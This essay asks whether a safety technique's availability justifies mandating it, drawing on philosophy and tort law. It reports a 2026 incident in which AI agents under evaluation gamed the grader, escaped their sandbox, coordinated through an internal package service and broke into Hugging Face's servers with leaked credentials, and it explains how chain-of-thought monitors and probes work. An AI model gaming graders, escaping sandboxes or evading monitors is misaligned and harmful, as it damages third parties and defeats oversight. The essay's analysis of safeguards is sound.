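# Whether the Availability of a Safety Technique Justifies Mandating Its Use

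## What does it mean to require a safety technique?

A safety technique is a method or device for preventing or detecting harm. Examples include stability control in cars and programs that scan an AI model's written reasoning and raise an alarm at signs of a dangerous plan. Once such a technique exists, somebody usually proposes requiring its use, often with little justification beyond the fact that it exists. Whether to require a safety technique became a practical question for companies that develop advanced AI in July 2026, after an incident that a monitoring tool might have stopped.

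### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software tools) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and cut them off from the internet. The agents could still reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they used Artifactory to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to send requests to the internet.

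Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 joined the attack. They already knew how to produce the flags and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the automatic scorer, which they were trying to fool. OpenAI's separate technical report adds that the agents obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it with Hugging Face a day later.

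OpenAI already had a tool for detecting such activity, called chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring. Current models write out intermediate reasoning, or a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually a second model, reads this text to detect harmful plans or actions. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents this way, but not these evaluations. OpenAI wrote that if the system it deployed by late August had been running, it "would have caught" the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

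OpenAI's claim is an unqualified statement about what would have happened. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) restates it as "would likely have caught", which is safer. OpenAI was describing its August system, not the one it had in July. For its retrospective reviews, it had also improved the monitor's recall (the share of bad behavior that the monitor flags) on the specific kinds of behavior involved in the incident, so it knew what to look for. METR did not check the claim because confirming the assertions in OpenAI's report was outside the investigation's scope.

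Detecting a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. On June 27, a conventional security tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run. Responders found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on. A page from a CoT monitor in July would have gone to an organisation that had seen no need to stop the June run less than two weeks earlier.

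Besides CoT monitoring, the agents lacked the standing instructions, automatic review of risky actions and safety classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with its production instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left some of these protections off on purpose, because the evaluation was meant to measure what the models can do without restraints. A monitor that only reads the models' reasoning would not have affected that measurement, so its absence is harder to excuse. But anyone who proposes a rule based on the incident has to explain why it should require CoT monitoring and not the other safeguards.

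The argument for a mandate is that the technique existed, the developer had it in house, and the harm happened in the one place where it was off, so developers should have to switch it on. OpenAI has drawn that conclusion for itself. It now requires CoT monitoring for all training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, use tools. A legislature could draw the same conclusion for the whole industry, but we still need to test whether those grounds would justify a legal duty.

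### What "available" can mean

Much of the pull of the inference comes from the word "available", which people use for at least four things.

The thinnest is that somebody has invented the technique. CoT monitoring passes, and so does a great deal that has never left the laboratory.

Someone who calls a technique available may instead mean that researchers have shown it to work. OpenAI's retrospective result is evidence about one incident, whose details the company already knew. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting harm in a single agent's record differs from raising useful alerts across millions of records. OpenAI did review millions of records after the fact, though a reviewer with hindsight has an easier job than one who must decide whether to halt a run in progress. The objection does not establish that monitoring fails at scale, but it does show that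 a technique can have good evidence behind it in one setting and very little in the setting that a rule would govern.

Monitoring also costs money, because a CoT monitor is itself a model and needs computing power for everything it reads. OpenAI says that it is investing significantly more computing resources in monitoring since the incident. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which it received free, on an investigation that covered about 1,300 very long transcripts. That work was forensic and included experiments, so the figure is no guide to the price of routine monitoring, but it does suggest that machine reading on this scale is not a negligible expense for a small firm. Developers may also give up some capability to keep a model's reasoning readable, which is less visible than the spending. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an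 industry body, gives the example of a developer that passes up a slightly more capable model because the change would make its reasoning much harder to read. This loss is usually called the monitorability tax.

Finally, some firms may be able to use a technique that others cannot. OpenAI can read the raw reasoning of its own models, but a company that builds a product on somebody else's model often cannot. Davies and Bearman explain that developers withhold the raw text because rivals could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. If a developer's models reasoned entirely in internal numbers rather than text, a CoT monitor would have nothing to read, although Davies and Bearman know of no frontier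 model confirmed to work that way. Availability in this sense therefore depends on whom the rule covers, and is easiest to secure if the rule covers only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

A technique can be available in one of these senses but not in another. For example, it may be cheap and open to everyone but useless, or it may work well but be affordable for only one company. It is clearer to call a technique available when those who would have to use it can do so now, at a cost they can bear, and to treat its effectiveness separately. Anyone who argues for a mandate then has to address both availability and effectiveness.

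### Four forms of rule

"Require" is no more precise than "available". A safety rule can take at least four forms, and only one of them compels the use of a particular tool.

A technique mandate names the technique that a firm must use. OpenAI's new internal requirement has this form, though no outsider imposed it and OpenAI could presumably withdraw it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* mentions a proposal in Congress to require kill switches on the most powerful models. That proposal would be a technique mandate if it prescribed a particular shutdown mechanism, but not if it required only that the developer be able to stop the model within a minute.

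A performance standard sets a result and leaves the means open. For monitoring, such a standard might require that no more than a stated share of harmful actions get past a developer's safeguards, whatever those safeguards are. Clear examples in AI are hard to find. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, resembles a performance standard in leaving the means open. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers liable if they fail to put "reasonable safeguards" against hacking in place when they knew, or had reason to know, what their agents could do. But the bill sets no result that a developer could measure in advance, so it is better described as a liability rule.

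A management-based rule requires a firm to analyse its own risks, then plan and document its safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill largely of this kind. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the bill as requiring developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and undergo regular review by outside evaluators. The framework behind the bill covers developers of very large models only if they have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The requirements in that summary do not include CoT monitoring, so a developer could put it in the safety plan or leave it out and defend a different arrangement to the evaluators.

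A disclosure rule requires a firm to report what it does or measures, but not to adopt any particular practice. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on a Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Davies and Bearman want narrower disclosure about CoT monitoring itself. Developers would report, for instance, how readable their models' reasoning is and what proportion of harmful behavior evades the monitor. They would publish that proportion, but no rule would set a maximum for it.

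Actual statutes mix these forms of requirement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, a combination of management-based duties and disclosure.

### How the tools work

CoT monitoring depends on how today's language models compute. A model writes text in small units called tokens, and it produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack within one pass, so a result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it down as a token and processes that token on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must at some point go through the written text, which serves as the model's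 working memory. People can by default read this text because models learn to write from human language. Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of a model's reasoning must appear in the text for hard enough tasks, not that all of it does.

The monitoring itself goes as follows.

1. The developer's software records the agent's reasoning along with its actions, such as the commands it ran and the sites it contacted.
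2. A second model reads the record, with instructions about what to look for. The list at OpenAI includes deception, cheating, data theft, circumvention of security controls, sabotage and destructive behavior.
3. If the second model finds a likely match, it flags the passage.
4. Software or staff respond. They can block the action, substitute a safer one or examine the case more closely. OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe flags page them at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

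The method's appeal is clear from the July incident, in which an agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A log of actions alone might show only requests with a valid credential, which ordinary software sends all day. The reasoning shows that the credential was leaked and the target was possibly out of bounds.

A model's monitorability is how far its written reasoning lets a monitor detect what the model is doing. Davies and Bearman break it down into a chain of five conditions, in which the later ones hardly matter if an early one fails. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the reasoning must be in readable human language, and it must reflect the computation the model actually performs. The monitor must then catch harmful behavior when the text reveals it, and reading the text must improve on watching the model's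 actions alone.

Interpretability tools examine the model's internal computations rather than its text. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on these numbers. To build one for deception, they collect passages in which the model deceives and others in which it does not, run the model on both, save the activations at a chosen layer, and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. In the simplest case, the classifier is a weighted sum, *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. The probe raises an alarm when *s* passes a threshold. This takes much less computation than running the model, so a probe can run on every token. However, researchers must decide beforehand what to look for, and they need labelled examples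 of it.

The other main kind of tool starts without labels. A single activation seldom represents a single idea, since it may be high for several unrelated topics. Feature-based methods therefore try to break the whole list of activations into parts that a person can name. In a common version, the sparse autoencoder, researchers train a separate network to approximate each list of activations by combining a few patterns from a very large set: *h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where nearly all of the coefficients *a* are zero. Each pattern *d* is a feature. People or another model then name each feature based on the passages in which it is most active, for example "legal language" or "mistakes in computer code". The tool can then list the named features that are active at a given moment, including some that nobody had thought to search for. The names are guesses from examples and can be wrong.

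Probes and feature-based methods both need access to a model's activations. A business that queries another company's model over the internet normally receives text but not the activations, so a rule requiring either method would in practice have to apply to whoever runs the model.

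## Does the existence of a technique give a reason to require it?

The existence of a safety technique may be a reason to require it, and American courts have sometimes given it considerable weight. But "we can" does not by itself imply "we ought to". Philosophers of technology call this inference the technological imperative and have argued about it since the 1960s, and their criticism of it is correct. Many people would make a less crude version of the inference by concluding, just from the fact that OpenAI had a monitor, that the law should require one.

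### "Can implies ought"

The best-known label for the step is "'Can' implies 'Ought'", the subtitle of Hasan Ozbekhan's essay *The triumph of technology* (1967). Ozbekhan was a systems scientist who directed planning at the System Development Corporation, the Californian software and military research company that published the essay. It appeared again in Anderson's *Planning for diversity and choice* (1968), the record of an October 1966 conference on possible futures and how to plan for them.

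Ozbekhan, who was attacking the slogan, argued that planners should first settle their norms, meaning what a society wants and why. Only then should they ask what is feasible, and they should judge feasibility in light of those norms. In *The Triumph of Technology*, he expected this order to free policy making from "expediency" and let people think about its "relevance" instead. A legislator who hears that a company has a monitor and drafts a bill requiring it has started with what is feasible and then looked for a purpose. In Ozbekhan's order, the legislator would first identify the harms the public most wants to prevent, then find out whether the monitor is a good way to prevent them.

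The phrase "technological imperative" covers three claims that people often confuse. The moral claim is that people *ought* to do whatever technology makes possible. The practical claim is that they *must*, because the systems they already depend on leave them no workable alternative. The predictive claim is that they eventually *will*, regardless of what anyone thinks.

Only the moral reading could support a mandate. If every developer will adopt CoT monitoring anyway, as the predictive reading implies, requiring it by law would at most change when they do so. The predictive reading is also not generally true. Inventors have produced many devices that nobody adopted, and many countries have banned attempts to clone human beings, although researchers have cloned other mammals since the 1990s. Medicine does offer the predictive reading some support. *When means become ends*, by the Norwegian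 medical ethicist Bjørn Hofmann, reports that once researchers use a medical technology, clinicians tend to use it too, almost regardless of the evidence on how well it works. This tendency needs explaining, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to use the technology.

On the practical reading, "must" depends on a purpose that usually goes unstated. A hospital that has moved all its records onto computers must keep the computers running to go on treating patients. A developer with a thousand agents at work doesn't have enough staff to read everything they write, so it must use automated monitors, but only if it wants to know what the agents are doing.

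The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto generalised this point in 1990. He argued that determinists, who think technology develops by its own internal laws, and voluntarists, who think people can steer it however they like, are both only partly right. Technology does influence what people value and how they behave, but any order it seems to give depends on accepting some value. The order's full form is "if you want *G*, and technique *T* is the way to get *G*, then use *T*". People who don't want *G*, or who want something else more, can decline. Niiniluoto therefore rejected as invalid the principle "can implies ought", which he took to mean that people should realise all technological possibilities.

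The principle that a developer ought to do whatever it can is also inconsistent. A developer can train its next model to reason in readable English. If it could also train the model to reason entirely in internal numbers, the principle would require it to do both, which is impossible with the same model. Choosing between them requires some reason other than the fact that each is possible.

Hofmann was more concerned with how people use the idea of a technological imperative than with its logic. For *Is There a Technological Imperative in Health Care?* (2002), he reviewed the medical literature and found many descriptions and explanations of the imperative, some of which he considered unimportant. He took seriously the version in which technology reduces our responsibility for what we do, as when a doctor says "we had the scanner, so we scanned." Hofmann denies that any imperative can free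 people in this way. He argues that they remain responsible when developing, producing, advertising, assessing, implementing, using and banishing a technology. In a later essay, he adds that belief in the imperative can be self-fulfilling. People who think they have no choice stop assessing the technology, it spreads, and the spread then looks like proof that nobody had a choice.

Hofmann replaces the technological imperative with a moral one. More possibilities bring more responsibility, above all to assess a technology properly. This is awkward for both sides of the argument about mandates. A regulator who says "the monitor existed, so we had to require it" is making the doctor's excuse, and so, in a similar way, is a developer who says "nobody required the monitor, so we had no decision to make."

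Hofmann also separates a technology's function from the further purposes people have for it. A respirator's function is to keep someone breathing, and anyone who accepts respirators accepts that this is worthwhile. An ultrasound machine's function is to make images of the inside of the body. Ultrasound made it pressing to decide whether parents may use those images to select among fetuses, but that question is separate from the machine's function. A CoT monitor resembles the ultrasound machine. It picks out passages that match its instructions, and its operator can set it to look for stolen credentials or for users who criticise the company. We therefore can't infer the purpose of a rule requiring the monitor from the fact that the monitor exists.

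### The missing premises

The argument that these critics reject is short:

1. Technique *T* exists, and developers can use it.
2. So the law should require developers to use *T*.

The conclusion doesn't follow. But hardly anybody who proposes a mandate means only this. Usually they have further premises in mind that seem too obvious to state. Written out, the argument goes something like this:

1. Developers can use *T* now, at a cost they can bear.
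2. Without *T*, their work carries a risk of serious harm.
3. *T* reduces that harm in the setting that the rule would govern.
4. The reduction is worth what *T* costs, counting money, false alarms and lost capability.
5. A legal duty would bring about use of *T*, or better use of it, that would not happen otherwise.
6. No milder rule would reduce the harm as well.
7. If 1 to 6 are true, the law should require *T*.
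8. So the law should require developers to use *T*.

This version is valid, so an opponent has to deny one of the premises. The existence of *T* bears mainly on premise 1. It may be slight evidence for premises 2 and 3, since someone thought the harm was worth building a device to prevent, but people also build devices against imaginary harms.

Each premise can fail while the ones before it hold. A tsunami siren is cheap and easy to install, but premise 2 is false for a village high in the Andes, which has no use for one. Premise 3 can fail less obviously, because a monitor reduces harm only if somebody acts on its alarms. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders let a run continue after an alert. A rule that required only the monitor would depend on staff responding better next time. To make premise 3 plausible, *T* probably has to include the response as well as the alarm.

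Premise 4 is about proportion. Anyone who accepts the first four premises should probably agree that developers ought to use *T*, but they can still deny that the law should require it. People ought to keep their promises to friends, for example, but hardly anyone wants the law to make them. Much of the argument about mandates is about premises 5 and 6, which move from the claim that developers ought to use *T* to the claim that the state ought to require it.

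Whether premise 5 is true depends on the firm. OpenAI already requires itself to use CoT monitoring for its strongest models, so a statute would add little this year, but it would stop OpenAI from dropping the practice later, when a competitor is ahead or computing power is short. The statute would add much more for a rival that does no monitoring, and nothing for a firm that installs the monitor to satisfy an inspector and then ignores its alerts.

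For premise 6, a supporter has to compare the mandate with a performance standard, a management-based rule, a disclosure rule and plain liability. The incident doesn't settle that comparison, because other safeguards were off too. A rule that required developers to keep agents from breaking into other people's servers, but let them choose the method, would have covered the same conduct. The supporter therefore needs a reason to require a particular tool. A good reason might be that an inspector can check in an afternoon whether a monitor is running, while nobody yet knows how to measure whether a developer's method keeps agents from breaking out before something has gone wrong.

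Premise 7 contains most of Niiniluoto's value premise, and the words "serious" in premise 2 and "worth" in premise 4 contain the rest. Some people would reject premise 7 because they think the state should never tell a private firm how to do its work, even where that would do some good. Others would find the list too strict. If a great many lives were at risk, they might accept a mandate on weak evidence that the technique works, or without proof that every milder rule would do worse. Their position is reasonable up to a point, since a small cut in an enormous risk can be worth a lot. But it still needs some evidence for premise 3, because a technique that doesn't prevent any harm has no value, however large the risk.

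OpenAI had a monitor but was not running it where the harm happened. This establishes premise 1 for OpenAI, supports premise 2 and gives some support to premise 3. It has little bearing on premises 4, 5 and 6.

### What availability does contribute

The best reply on behalf of mandates starts from the converse principle, "ought implies can", which holds that a person has a duty to do something only if the person can do it. Most philosophers accept some form of this principle. Hofmann relies on it himself when he says that we are responsible only for what we can do something about. In political philosophy it serves as a constraint on proposals. *The Concept of Feasibility* notes that critics often reject a practical or theoretical proposal simply because nobody could carry it out.

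"Ought implies can" makes availability a necessary condition of a duty to use a technique, but it doesn't entail that availability is sufficient. If a duty is not in force only because it is impossible to carry out, however, a technique that makes it possible removes that excuse and brings the duty into force.

An example from Hofmann shows how strong a reason the existence of a technique can give. Hofmann argues that if a respirator is available and would save a dying child, we can't choose to leave it in the cupboard. This is a reply to defenders of the view that technology is neutral, who say that we can always choose whether to use it. Before anyone had built a respirator, doctors already had a duty to help a child who could not breathe, but they could do very little. The respirator made that vague duty ("help this child if you can") definite ("connect the respirator"). The other premises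 are so obvious in this case that nobody would bother to state them: the child will die without help, the respirator works, and nothing else will.

A developer has a similar general duty to take care that its agents don't break into other people's computers. When agents exchange tens of thousands of messages, human staff can't read them in time, and a developer with no other way to read them could honestly say it was unable to. Once a second model can read the messages, the developer no longer has that excuse. If the monitor works and the developer has no comparable safeguard, taking care may now require running the monitor. The technique's availability is then a reason to require it, and the critique of the technological imperative doesn't apply, because the duty existed before the technique did.

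The reply doesn't fully justify mandating a particular technique, though. If several methods would satisfy the general duty, the developer must use one of them but may choose which. For example, it could cut its agents off from the internet more thoroughly or block risky commands before they run. Cost also makes it harder to say what a developer "can" do. A doctor standing next to an idle respirator can clearly use it, but it is much less clear that a small company "can" use a monitor if it could afford one only by cancelling something else. In that case, we again have to weigh costs against benefits.

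People can still be bound by an obligation they have made themselves unable to meet. A tenant who gambles away the rent still owes it. Similarly, if a developer could realistically have trained a model with readable reasoning but chose a design that no monitor could read, it would have a weak excuse in saying that monitoring was impossible.

### The tugboat radios

Long before AI, judges had to work out how a new device gives rise to a duty to use it. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. A barge from each tow sank off New Jersey in an easterly gale. The government broadcast weather reports by radio twice a day, and the evening report before the storm had warned of strengthening winds, but neither tug received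 it. The masters had their own radio sets on board, but these didn't work, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

The trial judge found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs and held the owner to that custom. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand found no such custom, since only one line supplied its tugs with radios, but he still held the tugs unseaworthy. He reasoned that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts ultimately decide what prudence requires.

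People who quote that sentence to argue that available devices are compulsory leave out the rest of the opinion. Hand also found that an adequate radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if someone maintained it. He found that tugs with heavy barges strung out half a mile behind them could hardly manoeuvre, so they needed early warning more than other ships did, and could get it only by radio. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have sought shelter if he had heard such a report. These findings correspond closely to premises 1 to 4 and part of premise 6. The master's testimony addresses whether the people who got the warning would have acted on it, which is where the monitoring argument is weak.

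Some owners had radios, and Hand inferred from this that where some have thought a device necessary, a court can say that they were right and the others too slack. That is a little hasty, since the line with radios may have worked rougher waters. But the inference has some merit, because a firm that pays for a safeguard presumably thinks it works, and a rival that wants to do without it should be able to say why.

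There is also a case for trusting the custom of a trade. Barge owners hire tugs, so they can ask for radios and pay a little more for towing. If they don't ask, perhaps the radios aren't worth the money. This argument is much weaker when the victim is a stranger. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract with OpenAI that would have let it ask the company to monitor its evaluations.

### The Hand formula

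Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed this weighing in algebraic terms. The barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour after a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull, and sank with her cargo. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have noticed the leak and called nearby tugs that had pumps. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving her unattended.

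Hand named three quantities: the burden of the precaution, *B*; the probability of the accident, *P*; and the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

He thought the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the January days were short and the wartime harbour was crowded.

As it stands, the formula assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. Few precautions do, so the better comparison is between the burden and the part of the expected loss that the precaution would remove. If *e* is the share of incidents that it prevents, the test becomes

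*B* < *e* × *P* × *L*.

Suppose a monitor costs a developer $10 million a year. Without it, the developer has a 2 percent chance each year of an incident that would cause $2 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $40 million a year. If the monitor prevents half of such incidents, it saves an average of $20 million a year and is well worth its price. If it prevents only a fifth, it saves $8 million, and the developer would do better to spend the money on something else. It breaks even if it prevents a quarter. Someone who used the original formula carelessly would compare $10 million with the full expected loss of $40 million and call the developer negligent for not using the monitor in both cases.

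| Yearly chance of an incident | Share prevented | Average saving per year | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | one half | $20 million | +$10 million |
| 2% | one quarter | $10 million | $0 |
| 2% | one fifth | $8 million | −$2 million |
| 0.5% | one half | $5 million | −$5 million |

The last row matters because nobody knows the true probability. The monitor has to prevent a quarter of incidents to pay for itself if the probability is 2 percent, and all of them if it is 0.5 percent. So two people who agree about how well the monitor works can still disagree about whether a developer should have bought it. Hand wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that courts can hardly ever estimate the numbers in the formula. The formula is therefore a guide to what a judge should consider rather than a method of calculation.

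A monitor's value also depends on which other safeguards are in place. Suppose that the developer first blocks its agents' access to outside servers, at little cost, and that this halves the chance of an incident to 1 percent. The expected loss falls to $20 million. A monitor that prevents half of the remaining incidents then saves $10 million, which is exactly what it costs, so a monitor that was clearly worth buying on its own now only breaks even. An estimate of what a monitor is worth to OpenAI therefore has to treat the company's production instructions and software as already in place.

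### From one defendant to everyone

If a court went through this analysis and found a developer negligent for running an evaluation without a monitor, the finding would give some support to a statute requiring monitors, but not enough to justify it.

A finding of negligence concerns one defendant in one situation, with the other safeguards it had at the time. Hand said in *Carroll Towing* that there was no general rule about when an owner must keep an attendant on a barge, and he decided only the case in front of him. A later defendant can argue that its situation was different or that it used a substitute that worked as well. Neither argument helps under a technique mandate, because a firm breaks the law by leaving the named tool off, even if nothing goes wrong. Negligence law also makes careless people pay for the harm they cause, but doesn't order anyone to install anything. Fear of liability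 can lead a whole industry to adopt a device, but each firm remains free to find a better one.

Firms also differ in the risk they face. Suppose a statute required twenty firms to use the monitor from the example, which costs $10 million a year and prevents half of incidents. Two of the firms run powerful agents and face the 2 percent risk, so each has a net gain of $10 million a year. The other eighteen run weaker systems and face a risk of 0.1 percent. Their expected loss is $2 million each, of which the monitor saves $1 million, so each is $9 million worse off. Across the industry, the gains total $20 million and the losses $162 million. A rule for all twenty would therefore be a mistake, even though the two riskier firms would have been negligent without a monitor. A rule for those two alone would be a good one. A size threshold like the one behind Anthropic's draft bill is an attempt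 to write such a rule, although revenue is only a rough guide to risk.

The US Supreme Court once turned a judgment about reasonable care into a fixed rule, then backed away from it. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), a train had killed a driver at a level crossing. Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who can't otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* concerned a truck driver at a crossing where boxcars blocked the view. A train could have arrived while he was climbing down, looking along the track and walking back to his seat, so a precaution that was sensible at some crossings might have been useless at this one. Justice Cardozo limited the earlier ruling and warned against turning standards of behaviour into rules of law.

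In one respect, however, the case for a statute can be stronger than the case for a negligence finding. Suppose a firm with the 2 percent risk is worth only $200 million. It can't pay more than that, whatever damage its agents do, so its own expected loss is $4 million a year. A monitor that prevents half of incidents saves the firm $2 million and costs it $10 million. The firm therefore has a financial reason to leave the monitor off, even if it knows a court would find it negligent. In this case a legal duty would add something that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't, and premise 5 is true.

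When a regulator writes rules for everyone, courts may require it to establish the size of the problem before it demands whatever is feasible. The Supreme Court did so in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, had lowered the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1 in workplace air. It hadn't estimated how many cancers exposure under the old limit was causing. Its policy was that, where nobody could identify a safe level of a carcinogen, the limit should be the lowest that industry could achieve while remaining viable. This policy comes close to "can implies ought", with the prevention of cancer as the value premise.

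The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, read the statute to mean that OSHA must first find that workers faced a significant risk and that the new limit would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He didn't ask for exact figures, and he allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that when the science is uncertain, such a burden leaves workers exposed while the agency looks for proof.

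A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court added that once OSHA has found a significant risk, it doesn't have to weigh costs against benefits. Congress had already done the weighing when it told the agency to protect workers as far as feasible, and "feasible" meant "capable of being done". So under this statute the agency must follow the order Ozbekhan wanted planners to follow. It must first show that there is a serious harm to prevent, and only then can what is feasible determine how strict the rule should be.

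The Benzene case interprets one American statute, and it concerned a limit on exposure rather than a named tool. Congress could require CoT monitoring without any finding of significant risk. Requiring such a finding still seems about right as a standard of argument for premise 2, though it would be harder to satisfy for AI than for benzene. OSHA could draw on studies of workers who had breathed benzene for years, whereas a regulator of AI agents would have a handful of incidents, most of them from tests. Marshall's objection therefore has more force here, because many break-ins by AI agents will have happened before anyone has good statistics on them. With benzene, OSHA did not make the finding and adopt the limit of 1 part per million until 1987, and until then employers could lawfully expose their workers to ten times as much.

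## Why do optional technologies often become compulsory?

OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could tighten the benzene limit, but much of the pressure to use a technique arises without such a finding. For example, no American statute requires hospitals to monitor every baby's heartbeat electronically throughout labour, yet most of them do. Going without a technique can become so difficult that hardly anyone does, long before a legislature considers requiring it.

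This happens in several ways, which often work together. They can spread a useless technique as well as a useful one.

### Radical monopoly

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich was more worried about what he called radical monopoly than about ordinary monopoly, which limits people to one seller. In a radical monopoly, one type of product takes over a need that people used to meet by themselves. Someone who can buy only one brand of soft drink can still drink water, but someone in Los Angeles who doesn't drive can't easily walk to work, because the city has grown around cars.

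A technology can become compulsory without anyone forbidding the alternative. Suppose that running a car costs a household $6,000 a year. While few of its neighbours drive, the shops are nearby, and getting about on foot takes time worth $1,000 a year. Once nearly everyone drives, the shops move to the edge of town, and walking takes time worth $10,000 a year. The household is now right to buy a car, but getting about costs it $5,000 a year more than it did at the start. Illich remarks that many more people are against cars than are against driving them. Competition puts the same pressure on businesses. A shop that takes only cash has to accept cards once its competitors do and customers stop carrying notes.

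A legal requirement may be the last step in making an optional technology compulsory. A generation before Illich wrote, Mexican families did nearly everything at a funeral except dig the grave and bless the body. The first funeral homes had trouble finding customers, but during the 1960s they gained control of new cemeteries and sold packages that included the casket, the service and embalming. Legislators were then starting to make the undertaker's services compulsory.

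Rules meant to protect people can also have this effect. Mexico set building standards to protect buyers from the construction industry, but people who built their own houses in their spare time couldn't meet them. In Massachusetts, the share of one-family homes that owners built themselves, or took full responsibility for building, fell from 32 percent in 1945 to 11 percent in 1970, although the tools had improved. Illich blames unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets for the decline. He doesn't separate their effect from that of rising incomes, which let more families pay a builder, so we can't tell from the figures how much the codes mattered. Even so, a monitoring rule modelled on what OpenAI can run might exclude a small developer that keeps its agents safe by simpler means.

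### Reverse adaptation

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that in large technical systems, people often adjust their goals to suit the means available, which he called "reverse adaptation". We usually imagine the opposite order, in which people settle on a goal, choose a tool and then judge the results by the goal.

His clearest example is machine-scored testing in American schools. The tests recorded only what pupils could show by filling in squares on a sheet during a four-hour exam. Many pupils spent much of their last school year practising for them. Teachers told the College Board, which ran the tests, that schools would stop valuing writing if the basic test didn't include it. Schools' educational aims had narrowed towards what the machine could score.

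Reverse adaptation makes a tool hard to refuse because people who do without it can no longer show that they are succeeding. Suppose a developer measures safety by the share of agent activity that its monitor has read. A team that makes its agents much less dangerous by cutting off their internet access gets no credit for this and has to install the monitor anyway.

Winner also argues that large technical organisations influence the politics that are supposed to regulate them. A company that sells a safety device, for instance, has an interest in a rule that makes everybody buy one. He says that people keep wanting and deciding things throughout, and he doesn't claim that technology runs itself. His evidence is a set of illustrations, which make the process believable but don't show how common it is. The process can also be reversed. The College Board added an essay to its main admissions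 test in 2005 and dropped it in 2021, so people could still argue about what the test was for.

### From routine to obligation

The anthropologist Barbara Koenig (1988), in *The Technological Imperative in Medical Practice*, studied how a new treatment comes to feel obligatory. She observed and interviewed people at twelve units in the United States and Britain that performed therapeutic plasma exchange, in which a machine replaces the liquid part of a patient's blood. Doctors use it for diseases in which the immune system attacks the body, such as myasthenia gravis, which weakens the muscles.

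Use of the treatment grew exponentially in the late 1970s. Manufacturers supplied technical help and spread the news, seriously ill patients wanted to try it, and doctors wanted to do research. As staff repeated the procedure, it went from an experiment to routine ward work. Doctors then began to see it as the standard of care and felt a moral duty to offer it, and leaving it out seemed like withholding something from the patient.

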